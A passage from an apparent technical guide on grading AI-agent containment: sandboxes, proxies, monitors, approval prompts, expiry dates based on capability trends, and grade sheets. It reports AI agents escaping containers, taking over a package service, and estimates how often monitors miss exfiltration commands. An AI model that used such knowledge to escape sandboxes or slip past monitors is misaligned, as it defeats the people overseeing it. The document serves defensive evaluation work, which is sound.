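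A good deal of evidence supports them. OpenAI gave many sessions one login and let a run continue after an alarm. Green points out that when OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July, it left a weeks-old, publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel unpatched. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that while OpenAI's engineers were strengthening the sandbox itself, nobody gave enough attention to a vulnerable bridge across its perimeter.

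Others put more weight on the models. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorses the conclusion of the trial in which GPT 5.6-Cyber kept escaping, that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough. iximiuz Labs takes a position in between. It was surprised by the agents' skill at combining several flaws into one route, but not by the kernel flaws themselves. OpenAI's agents also used flaws in the package service that nobody had reported, and patching quickly can't fix those.

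Ptacek states this as a belief and gives no test result to support it. Running a 2025 model in a copy of the old environment would be a fair way to check. I expect the model would exploit the shared login and perhaps miss some of the new flaws.

 

The dispute matters less for the grade than for deciding what to fix, because both sides agree that these sandboxes could not hold these agents. Better configuration would have closed the avoidable gaps, while a fast response would have helped against both those gaps and the unknown flaws.

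### The coding agent's layers together

For the database claim to fail, the agent must escape the container, reach the production network and find a credential. Keeping credentials out of the container is still the strongest measure, but only if the host has none either. The proxy may not help once the agent has escaped, because the host may have wider network access than the container. The company should therefore restrict the host's network separately, and run the monitor and the approval program on another machine. With those changes, no single kernel flaw would defeat every measure, and the agent would probably need many hours after the first alarm to reach the database. The joint grade can then be high, provided somebody responds to alarms at night and on weekends.

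The source code claim depends on whether the package site accepts uploads. If it does, a command to send a file has to get past only the monitor and a developer. Suppose the monitor misses 17% of such commands, an optimistic figure because the agent knows how the monitor works, and the developer misses 1%. If they fail independently, both miss 0.17%. But both read the agent's text, so a command that looks like routine work may fool both. At worst, every command that fools the developer also fools the monitor, and both miss 1%. Over 2,000 sessions with one attempt each, the chance that some code gets out is between 97% and almost 100%. If the company doesn't class the command as risky, no developer sees it, and 17% of attempts succeed.

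If the company instead stops every session at the first caught attempt until somebody finds the cause, the agent effectively gets one try. With the same monitor and developers, the risk falls to between 0.17% and 1%. The company couldn't stop all work for each of 40 false alarms a day, so this rule should cover only attempts to upload files, which the agent never needs to do in its normal work. Developers would have to report upload requests as well as refuse them.

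Blocking uploads at the proxy would be better still. The agent would then have to find a flaw in the proxy, which is likely to take longer and to leave strange requests in a log on a machine it doesn't control. A well-tested proxy might not withstand a month of undisturbed probing, but it could still support a good grade if the company reliably notices the probing and stops it within a day. The grader could test this by having someone start probing the proxy late on a Saturday night, without warning the staff on duty, and measuring the time until every session has stopped.

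## Estimating how long a grade will last as models improve

A month of attacks on the proxy, or a drill late on a Saturday night, tests the coding agent's containment against the models available at the time. The models that could attack the proxy will change over the next year, even if the proxy stays the same. When UK AISI released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026, no model it had tested could complete the hardest container escapes. Within two months, a newer model had completed all of them.

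A grade therefore needs an expiry date, after which nobody should rely on it without a new test. If the grade has no expiry date, the company will probably keep using it until something goes wrong.

### Time horizons

To set the date, a grader needs some idea of how fast the adversary is improving. The best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, that a model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and security tasks, and times them. It then gives each model six tries at every task, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon reflects the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works on them, and models typically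 finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

If a measure takes H expert hours to defeat, it will come within the horizon in

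t = 3.6 × log₂(H / 27) months

For a measure that takes an attacker 200 hours to defeat, 200 / 27 is about 7.4, or 2.9 doublings, which take about 10 months. A measure that takes 1,000 hours is 5.2 doublings away, or about 19 months, so five times as much work for the attacker gives the company only about eight more months.

The 200 hours will often come from a test in which nobody got past the proxy. If five testers each attack it for a 40-hour week and fail, the company has evidence that the proxy holds against about 200 hours of expert work, but getting past it could take 300 hours or 30,000. So the 10 months are an estimate of when a model could do as much as the testers did, and after that their failure is little evidence that the model would fail too.

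The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Expert hours to defeat | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 200 | 20 months | 12 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 1,000 | 36 months | 21 months | 19 months | 9 months |
| 5,000 | 53 months | 30 months | 27 months | 14 months |

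METR (2026) gives a doubling time of seven months from 2019 to 2025 in the original data. The nearest equivalent for security work is in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US think tank IAPS, which reports a UK government assessment that AI hacking capabilities double every four months, down from eight. This gives a growth rate but no starting point in expert hours, so a grader still has to use METR's figure of 27 hours. The last column shows what would happen if progress became twice as fast.

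### What could make the date wrong

A 50% success rate is far too high a threshold for a barrier, because the coding agent has 2,000 sessions and needs to succeed in only one. Suppose a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long. A curve of the kind METR fits would give it a 15% chance of completing a 200-hour task today and a 4% chance of completing a 1,000-hour task. Nobody has checked the curve for tasks that long, so these figures suggest only that the first success could come long before the calculated date.

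Repeated attempts may also help less than those percentages suggest. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A grader can't tell from the horizon which of these groups the proxy would fall into.

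Another problem is that some long attacks are really many short ones. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. The search for a flaw in a program can often be split up in the same way. If the testers spent their 200 hours checking 200 parts of the proxy for an hour each, a model with a one-hour horizon could have done the same work. The number to put in the formula is the length of the longest piece of work that has to be done in order, which may be much less than the testers' total hours.

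The 27-hour starting point is uncertain too. METR reported in January 2026 that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 27-hour figure could be off by the same factor, the date for a 200-hour measure could move by about four months either way.

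Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons are far too long, comparing projections from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on AI's performance in their own work. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier than benchmark tasks. If break-ins were equally messy, a 200-hour measure would last about 18 months longer than the formula gives. However, an agent trying to send a file through a proxy can often see at once whether it worked. That makes the job more like a benchmark task than most office work is, so the company shouldn't count on the extra 18 months.

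The trend itself may speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the development of new AI. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The 3.6-month doubling time probably includes much of the speed-up already, so a grader shouldn't halve it because of this estimate. But if AI keeps making AI research faster, a doubling time of 1.8 months could become realistic.

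The trend could also have looked steeper than it was. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. Some of the early growth in models' time horizons therefore took little improvement in ability. This is a weaker objection to the recent doubling time, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

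Even specialists find it hard to tell a change in the trend from noise. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The November figure of 27 hours was close to the original forecast, but the comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks by then. A grader who rewrites every expiry date after each new model will mostly be reacting to this kind of noise.

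### Container escapes by level of difficulty

SandboxEscapeBench has the advantage of testing break-outs directly. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 tasks, each a container with a known weakness. The model is told to escape but not what the weakness is. A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long they would take a professional, and two others checked the ratings.

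In the original tests, each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Marchand and colleagues later tested newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens.

| Difficulty | Estimated expert time | Best models in the original tests | Claude Mythos Preview, with the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Under 30 minutes | High success rates | Escaped at least once in every task |
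| 3 | 30 minutes or more | 40% | Escaped at least once in every task |
| 4–5 | 1–2 hours for the hardest | 0% | Escaped at least once in every task |

UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* is the source of the expert time for the hardest tasks. In the original tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their attempts across all levels. Smaller models escaped much less often, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 18% and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, at 16%.

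Each of these containers had a deliberate weakness, so a perfect score doesn't mean that Mythos Preview can escape any container. Part of the improvement also came from a token budget 40 times larger. In the original tests, success rose by a roughly constant amount each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor. Claude Opus 4.6 is a fairer comparison because it also had 100 million tokens. It failed 31 times, compared with 14 for Mythos Preview. If each model made all 90 attempts, Opus 4.6 escaped in about 66% of them and Mythos Preview in about 84%. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the model had crashed it.

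A company can therefore make its grade out of date without changing the model, by raising the budget for each session. Many of the original attempts cost about $1, so price would not have discouraged anybody from raising it. Marchand and colleagues warn that finding no success at one budget doesn't rule out success at a larger one.

These results also show that METR's horizon can be a poor guide to security work. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks, yet it failed every escape at levels 4 and 5, the hardest of which would take an expert only an hour or two. A grader who relied on the horizon would have overestimated the danger Opus 4.5 posed to a container. But a grader who was reassured by those failures would have been wrong within months.

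Newer models don't always escape more often. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failures it stopped working before its budget ran out, and in nearly half of all its attempts it wrote something that looked like a refusal. Some of the drop may therefore be because GPT-5.2 was less willing to escape, rather than less able. A grader shouldn't treat a grade as valid for longer just because the latest model gave up early.

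### Jumps between models

On the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 produced 2 working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. The two models came out about two months apart. If capability doubles every four months, it would have grown by about 40% in that time, but the number of exploits grew about ninetyfold.

The target was easier to attack than a real browser, because Carlini and colleagues had left out Firefox's own sandbox and some of its other defenses. Another of their tests, without this simplification, showed a similar jump. They ran models on about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

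Such jumps don't necessarily contradict a smooth trend. Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all work. A model that completes each step 60% of the time will complete the whole attack 0.6% of the time. If the next model completes each step 95% of the time, it will complete the attack 60% of the time, a hundredfold increase. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview's ability a "step-change" and say they were most concerned that the model could both build the pieces of an attack and combine them into a complete one.

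A UK AISI test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network shows both kinds of progress. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and 22 in its best run. According to IAPS, Mythos Preview averaged 22, an increase of just over a third, but it finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

If a grader records only whether the testers got through, the company will see a series of zeros and then a breach. Recording how far they got gives earlier warning. For the proxy, the grader could note whether a model found any unusual behavior, could trigger that behavior reliably, and got any data out.

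The expiry date should also allow for sudden jumps. The longest horizon rose from about 5 hours with Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Opus 4.6 in two and a half months, an increase that would take about four and a half months at the trend's current pace. If a similar jump comes just after the test, and the 27-hour starting point is too low by a factor of 2.3, a 200-hour measure would last less than two months instead of 10, and a 1,000-hour measure would last about 10 months instead of 19.

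### When the company decides which model it faces

All these calculations are about the best models available, but the coding agent runs on whichever model the company has chosen. The database and source code claims cover only the model version now in use. If the company keeps that version for a year, the agent doesn't become more skilled, even if better models come out.

The grade can still go out of date, though more slowly. Other people will use newer models to find flaws in the kernel or the proxy, and once a flaw is published, an older model may be able to use it. When Marchand and colleagues told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 what kind of weakness a container had, both made much faster progress at small budgets. The outsider who plants instructions can also prepare an attack with any model on the market, whichever one the company has chosen.

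Newer models often resist planted instructions better, and when they do, keeping an old model only to preserve its grade would be a mistake. It makes more sense to test the containment with the new model before giving that model to the developers.

### When the overseer falls behind

The monitor's grade depends on two models, the one that acts and the one that watches. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, estimate the overseer's chance of success from the difference in strength between them. They treat oversight as a game and use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseen model's rating in the game is g points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

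1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

Equally strong players each win half the time. An overseer that is 200 points weaker wins 24% of the time, and one that is 400 points weaker wins 9%.

To fit the model to data, the researchers had language models of different strengths play four games against one another: a debate, a war game, the party game Mafia, and a contest in which one model hides a backdoor in code and another looks for it. They compared each model's skill in each role with its general rating on a public leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers. Skill rose roughly in a straight line with the rating, except for a flat stretch at each end. The weakest models play too badly for small improvements to matter, and the strongest have little left to gain.

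The slope of the line depends on the game. At a gap of 400 points in general rating, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in the debate game but only about 10% in the backdoor game, even when a chain of intermediate models bridged the gap. The monitor's job of reading commands seems more like the backdoor game, so a growing gap between agent and monitor would probably make the monitor much less effective.

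The model leaves out much of what decides a real grade. It gives the chance of winning one game, but the agent may try many times, and the company may stop every session after the first catch. It omits the proxy's fixed rules, which don't become weaker relative to the agent as it improves. A grader also can't use it to determine whether the two models share blind spots. AI control evaluations, a related field, estimate how much harm a model could do if it deliberately tried to get around a given set of safeguards.

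I would therefore not put an Elo-based percentage in a grade, but the direction of the curve is useful. If the company upgrades the coding agent but not the monitor, the monitor immediately becomes less effective. The company should upgrade both together and then re-test the monitor, because a stronger monitor from the same model family as the agent may still miss the same things the agent does.

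### Measures that don't wear out in the same way

Friction that comes from difficult work delays a better model less, but a fixed waiting period delays it just as long. In the worked example of the three alarms, the agent needed 20 hours to reach the database, and a company with a 4-hour response had an 80% chance of stopping it. If a new model does the same work in 5 hours, only the first alarm leaves enough time to respond, and the chance falls to 50%. Adding a three-hour wait before each login from an unfamiliar machine would bring the chance back to 80%.

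Mathematical barriers can also weaken as models improve. No amount of patience lets anyone guess a long random key, but a model may help find an attack that is better than guessing. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use, and it effectively halves the scheme's key strength. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so the attack put no real system at risk.

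If an attack on a scheme needs 2¹²⁸ steps, halving the key's strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts the attack to 2⁶⁴ steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer. A grader might have called the scheme a permanent barrier because no computer could get through 2¹²⁸ steps in any useful time, but the grader would have been assuming that no attack was faster than the best one known.

Schemes that have been in wide use for decades have stronger evidence behind them than HAWK did, but the evidence is of the same kind, because it consists of many people looking for weaknesses and not finding any. Their grades should have a very late expiry date rather than none. Whether a secret depends on mathematics also matters. An attacker who breaks the signature scheme can forge a signed access token, but a long random token that a server looks up in a list has no mathematical relationship to anything the attacker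 can see, so the attacker has to guess or steal it.

If a company removes a channel altogether, a better model can't find a cleverer way to use it. For example, the company could copy the packages it needs into the container before each session and then remove the proxy, leaving no route to the package site. To affect anything outside the container, the agent would have to escape or corrupt something that leaves with permission, such as a bug fix. This setup is less convenient, because the agent could no longer fetch a package that nobody had foreseen needing.

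If a measure works because a channel or credential is missing, its grade goes out of date when somebody restores that access. For example, a developer might paste in a password, or an administrator might open the network to fix a problem and forget to close it. Forecasts of AI progress won't predict these changes, so these measures need an automatic check at the start of every session more than an expiry date.

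### Whether defenders can keep up

The expiry formula treats the work needed to defeat a measure as fixed, but defenders can raise it by using the same models to find and fix flaws first. If defenders doubled the work needed every 3.6 months, the grade would never expire.

Mozilla's work on Firefox is the best example so far. Mozilla first had Opus 4.6 scan nearly 6,000 files of the browser's code. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, this produced 112 reports, of which 22 were confirmed security flaws. Fourteen were serious, equal to almost a fifth of the serious flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox in 2025. Mythos then found 271 flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* reports that Mozilla believes this shifts security in defenders' favor. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, also said that finding so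 many flaws at once "makes you stop to wonder whether it's even possible to keep up."

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run. They compare language models with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for protecting important open-source software. The researchers expect the transition to be difficult, however, and say attackers could have the advantage in the short term.

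The main difficulty is getting fixes to the machines that need them. IAPS cites figures showing that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and a confirmed attack using it fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025, and to 20 hours by April 2026. In a survey of organizations that run industrial equipment, only 15% installed fixes monthly or more often. The rest gain little when someone else finds and fixes a flaw.

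The software company is in a better position because it can replace a container image or a proxy in an hour without stopping a factory. If it uses a well-known proxy and installs updates the same day, it benefits from everyone else's searches for flaws. If it wrote the proxy itself, nobody else is looking, so it has to pay for the search. A company that regularly patches its proxy can reasonably set a later expiry date, but only after a new test has shown that the proxy has become harder to defeat. Mozilla's experience is ambiguous about whether patching achieves this. Fixing 271 flaws must have made Firefox safer, but the second search found twelve times as many as the first, so a third with a better model might well find more.

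### When to test the coding agent again

Since the calculated date could be wrong by many months, the company also needs a list of events that end the grade early:

| Event | What to re-test |
|---|---|
| The company switches the agent to a new model, or the provider updates the current one | The proxy, the container and the monitor, before developers use the new model |
| Sessions get a larger token budget, run longer, or keep more memory | The proxy and the container, with the new limits |
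| Somebody adds a tool, a connector or an allowed destination | Every route by which source code could leave |
| Somebody publishes a flaw in the kernel, the container software or the proxy | That component, as soon as the fix is in place, with the agent's sessions stopped until then |
| The container or the proxy crashes and nobody can explain why | Whatever crashed, after someone has read the agent's logs |
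| A test elsewhere defeats a similar measure, as when GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from a standard virtual machine | That measure, with a model at least as strong |

People are more likely to ignore a crash than any other event, because software often crashes and restarting it usually works. But Mythos Preview's failed escapes left crashed sandboxes behind, and in July OpenAI's responders only discovered that agents had taken over the package service because they were investigating an outage.

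The company also needs to set test dates in case none of these events happens. If the proxy has survived 200 hours of expert attack, a full test is due within 10 months. Allowing for both a jump and a bad starting point reduces that to less than two months, so a short test every two months makes sense in between. The testers could give the record of routes that failed last time to the strongest model they can get, and let it work on them for a few days in a copy of the environment. If the model gets further along any route than the previous testers did, the company should bring the full test forward, even if no data got out.

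The database claim needs fewer of these tests while it rests mainly on the absence of credentials, which the company already checks at the start of each session. A similar daily scan can cover the host. The company should still include the container and the host's network limits in the full test, because an agent that escapes the container could look for credentials in places neither scan covers.

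## Writing the grade and acting on it

By now the grader has a class, a cost estimate, a test record and an expiry date for each of the coding agent's containment measures, probably spread over several documents. The head of security has to use these to decide whether the agent may keep running and what to fix first. A grade sheet puts the information needed for that decision on a page or two.

### The finished sheet

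Every result, score and date in this sheet is illustrative. Suppose the company has limited the host's own network access, moved the monitor and the approval program to another machine, and bought a well-tested proxy. Testers finished on December 1, 2026, and used the same model version the agent runs on. Attack difficulty is given in Common Criteria points, with time counted in hours of work.

| Measure | What it should do | Class | Attack cost | Over 2,000 sessions | Depends on |
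|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No production credentials | Leave nothing to steal in the container or on the host | Barrier | No direct attack | Retrying gains nothing | Nobody pasting in a password |
| Proxy, uploads | Keep files from reaching the package site | Open route | 0–3 | Almost certain to fail | The monitor alone |
| Proxy, other traffic | Pass nothing except package downloads | Barrier | 13–35 | Only new ideas count | Staff noticing a long search |
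| Container | Keep the agent off the host | Friction | 6–7 | One escape serves every later session | Prompt kernel updates |
| Host network limits | Stop an agent that has reached the host | Barrier, by design | 10–35 | Only new ideas count | A separate machine enforcing them |
| Developer approval | Stop risky commands | Friction | 0–5 | Almost certain to fail | Text the agent wrote |
| Monitor | Stop harmful commands | Friction | 0–5 | Almost certain to fail | Text the agent wrote |

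The second half of the sheet gives the reasons for believing the first.

| Measure | Test evidence | Confidence | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| No production credentials | Scans of last month's 2,000 sessions and daily scans of the host found none; the scanner caught 60 of 60 planted ones | High | The next scan |
| Proxy, uploads | A harmless file arrived on the first try | High | The company changes the rule |
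| Proxy, other traffic | Nobody got through in 200 expert hours or 300 separate model runs; the testers found a planted flaw | Medium | February 1, 2027 |
| Container | The model reached the host in 11 hours | High | The company replaces the container |
| Host network limits | Nobody got through in 16 expert hours | Low | No date yet |
| Developer approval | Developers approved 3 of 300 fake harmful requests | High | February 1, 2027 |
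| Monitor | It missed 51 of 300 harmful commands | High | Either model changes |

Confidence is high if a direct check settled the question, or if testers as strong as the stated adversary had at least as much time. It is medium if capable testers had less time than the adversary but found a planted flaw, and low if the evidence is weaker than that. The proxy gets only medium confidence because the testers had 200 hours and the agent could have 2,000. Still, 200 hours is about five weeks of expert work, so their failure to get past it raised the low end of the proxy's range from 10 points to 13.

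The grader also timed the company's response to an alarm. In one unannounced drill late on a Saturday, the company took 35 hours to stop every session.

The joint grades follow from the two tables:

| Claim | Strength | Confidence | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent will not read or change the production database | Should hold, if the host's network limits do | Low | No date before a longer test |
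| The agent will not send source code out | Does not hold | High | The company blocks uploads |

Each entry needs enough supporting detail for someone else to check it. The Common Criteria (2022) require evaluators to report their methods, constraints and assumptions, and to list every item of evidence with its issuer, title and version. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) gives the example of a robot test in which a missing calibration file can make a complete record of forces useless as evidence of safety. If nobody wrote down which version of the proxy's rules the testers attacked, their 200 hours would likewise be weak evidence.

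### Why strength and confidence need separate entries

If the company had asked for a single letter grade, both claims might have received a C. The database claim would get it because a good design has had little testing, and the source code claim because thorough testing found a bad hole among several sound measures. But the company should pay for more testing only on the database claim. Testing has already found the hole in the source code claim, so more of it would waste money, and the company has to change the proxy.

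Low confidence in a strong design is also harder to plan around than high confidence in a modest one. Developer approval fails about once in a hundred harmful requests. The company can plan for that, for instance by relying on approval to catch accidents and on another measure to stop a persistent agent. The host's network limits are harder to plan around because they might hold for years or fail next week.

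The Common Criteria distinguish attack potential, the effort needed to exploit a flaw, from assurance, the "grounds for confidence" that a product meets its security requirements. Their seven evaluation levels, EAL1 to EAL7, provide increasing assurance, but the resistance they demand doesn't rise at every step. At both EAL2 and EAL3, evaluators must show that the product resists attackers with Basic attack potential. EAL3 still gives more assurance because the tests cover more of the product and the developer needs controls against tampering during development. A product that moves from EAL2 to EAL3 may be no harder to break into, but buyers have better reason to believe the seller's claims about its resistance.

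At most other steps both go up together, so the level number alone still doesn't separate them. EAL4, for example, requires resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers, and EAL5 to Moderate ones. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which sets out the EU's certification scheme, deals with this by requiring a certified product's label to show the level of vulnerability analysis next to the overall assurance level.

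In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) rate 40 capabilities of AI agents, such as protecting secrets, from 0 to 3, and separately record how strong the evidence is, from documentation up to independent testing. When they graded 30 public agents from code and documentation alone, none could earn more than two of the seven stripes, because the higher levels require the safety behaviors to appear in actual runs.

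In their reliability check, AI judges that saw the same evidence twice gave the same level to 27 of the 30 agents, but when the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. Nobody has yet validated the levels themselves, but a grader who writes "medium" without listing the evidence has probably left out what most affects the grade.

Confidence could also be given as a number. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, usually makes a yes-or-no claim without telling the decision-maker how likely it is to be true. It proposes adding a probability, which would help a developer see which doubts matter most and when to stop testing. A probability would be better where there is enough data to support it, as with the 300 fake requests. For the host's network limits, a figure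 like 80% would mostly be a guess, and readers would forget that, so three words with written definitions seem safer.

### What the sheet changes

Without the sheet, the company might well have spent its next security budget on approval prompts, since they are easy to add and visible to everyone. The table compares that choice with three alternatives. The figures are based on one attempt per session to upload source code and, for the database, the earlier example of a 20-hour attack with three alarms. All the figures are illustrative, including those for lost usefulness.

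| Change | Chance that source code leaves in a month | Chance of stopping the database attack | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Almost 100% | 0% | None |
| A prompt for every network command | 97% to almost 100% | No change | About 5.5 hours of developers' time a day |
| Staff on call who stop all sessions within an hour | About 90% | 98% | About ten hours a day spent on false alarms |
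| A smaller proxy that allows only downloads | No longer possible by upload | No change | Almost none |
| No network path, with packages copied in beforehand | No longer possible by upload or through the proxy | No change | Five sessions a day wait for a missing package |

The prompts would help least. They would add a developer's check to the monitor's on every upload, but some code would still almost certainly get out over 2,000 sessions. The time estimate assumes 100 sessions a day, ten network commands per session and 20 seconds per prompt, and it doesn't include the effect of added approval fatigue.

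A faster response greatly strengthens the database claim but does little for the source code. About a dozen sessions start in an hour, and if each tries an upload that the monitor misses 17% of the time, at least one will probably succeed before anybody stops them. Software that ended every session at the first blocked upload would cut the chance to 17%. That is a large improvement from an automatic rule, but the risk is still high for source code, which nobody can recall once it has been uploaded.

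Removing the network path raises the source code grade most, since it closes the upload route and leaves no proxy to attack. The smaller proxy achieves most of the same gain and barely affects the agent's work, because the agent never needs to upload anything. The difference between them would be hard to see at first, because with either change an agent can still reach the host in 11 hours and try the host's network limits from there. Until somebody tests those limits properly, the source code claim can rise only from "does not hold" to "not yet known".

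So the company should block uploads the same day, without waiting for a new test, then pay for about 200 hours of testing on the host's network limits and put staff on call. The EU scheme similarly lets a manufacturer install a patch for a critical flaw while evaluators are still checking it.

If the testers fail to get past the host's limits, both claims could get "holds, medium confidence, until February 1, 2027". This grade also depends on response time. If staff notice an agent probing the network and stop it within a working day, the agent will have had about 100 hours, less than the testers had. Removing the network path can wait until a future test shows the proxy weakening, or until the source code becomes valuable enough to justify five delayed sessions a day.

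### Mistakes in the last step

The most tempting mistake when combining marks is to average them, which can spoil the result even if the grader did all the earlier work well. Suppose the grader gives 9 out of 10 for the missing credentials, 8 for the proxy's download rule, 7 for the host's network limits and 0 for uploads. The average is a respectable 6. If the company then strengthened the host's limits enough to earn a 9, the average would rise to 6.5, even though the source code would still be leaving through the package site. It is a reliable sign of this mistake if the score goes up when the company improves something the attack never touches.

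Singh and colleagues use a weakest-link rule, which rates a claim no higher than its weakest necessary evidence. Under the Common Criteria, an evaluation passes only if every part passes. Developers may add requirements to an evaluation level, but they can't claim a level minus one of its parts, so "sealed apart from uploads" would not count as a grade.

The grader should grade each route at least as high as its best layer, then give the claim the grade of its worst route. Taking the lowest mark on the sheet would be too harsh, because layers on the same route back each other up. The monitor is weak, for example, but this hardly matters on a route that the proxy blocks on its own.

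Adding up the attack scores of separate layers is no better than averaging them, because it can count the same expert twice. Suppose two layers each take an expert up to a day to defeat, which scores 6 points per layer. The sum is 12, or Enhanced-Basic. But one expert could defeat both in two days, which scores 7 points as a single attack and is still Basic. The whole route should therefore be scored as one attack.

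Totals of levels have a similar problem, which a grader can detect by renumbering the levels without changing their order. If that changes which system scores higher, the totals are meaningless. Suppose one system has two measures at level 3 and another has measures at levels 1 and 4. The first scores higher, 6 to 5. If the four levels become 1, 2, 4 and 8, the second scores higher, 9 to 8.

Some sheets record a grade for the design instead of the running system. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. The incidents it disclosed in July happened in an outside company's test environment, which that work had not covered. A good grade for Anthropic's own clusters would have been accurate but would not have helped with those incidents. The EU scheme requires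 the products a manufacturer sells as certified to be "strictly identical" to the one evaluated. For a sandbox, the grader should be suspicious if the evidence is all diagrams and policies, with no output from a live session.

The owner of a measure shouldn't grade it either. The Common Criteria assign the developer, the evaluator and the authority that issues certificates to different organizations to prevent undue influence, and the EU scheme bars self-assessment. A small company can't hire a laboratory for every sandbox, but it can give the grading to someone who didn't build the proxy and isn't responsible for its budget. It could save outside testers for the one or two rows that decide the joint grade.

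An outside grader is no protection if people inside can quietly dismiss the findings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. A finding that disappears between two versions of a grade sheet without a new test is a sign of the same problem.

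Finally, companies keep grades after replacing the model. This is the easiest mistake to catch, because a program can compare the model version on the sheet with the one in the agent's logs and block the session if they differ. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) calls for a new evaluation after a major change, defined as one to the product or its environment that may weaken the assurance in its certificate. Several minor changes can together count as a major one. Even an unchanged product may need a new assessment when the threats around it change, and a proxy is in a similar position when a stronger model is placed behind it. However, EU certificates can normally last up to five years, which is far too long for this sheet.

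### When the evidence is too thin

Two days of expert attack on the host's network limits is very little evidence of their strength, given that public models can already do some tasks that take an expert 27 hours. Writing "moderate" as a compromise between "strong" and "unknown" would be a mistake, because a moderate grade is a claim about the measure, and nobody has the evidence for it.

Under the Common Criteria, every verdict starts as inconclusive and stays that way until the evaluator can justify a pass or a fail. Naik and colleagues likewise report a level as undetermined, with a range, when they can't check its requirements. They did this for 12 of their 30 agents because the judges had not seen the necessary files.

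For the coding agent, the grader should write "undetermined" and add the reason, the test that would settle the question, and a date for that test. Until then, the measure should get no credit in the joint grade. The date matters because leaving the question open suits everybody, and a company could do so for a year. If the date passes without a test, the grader can record a fail.

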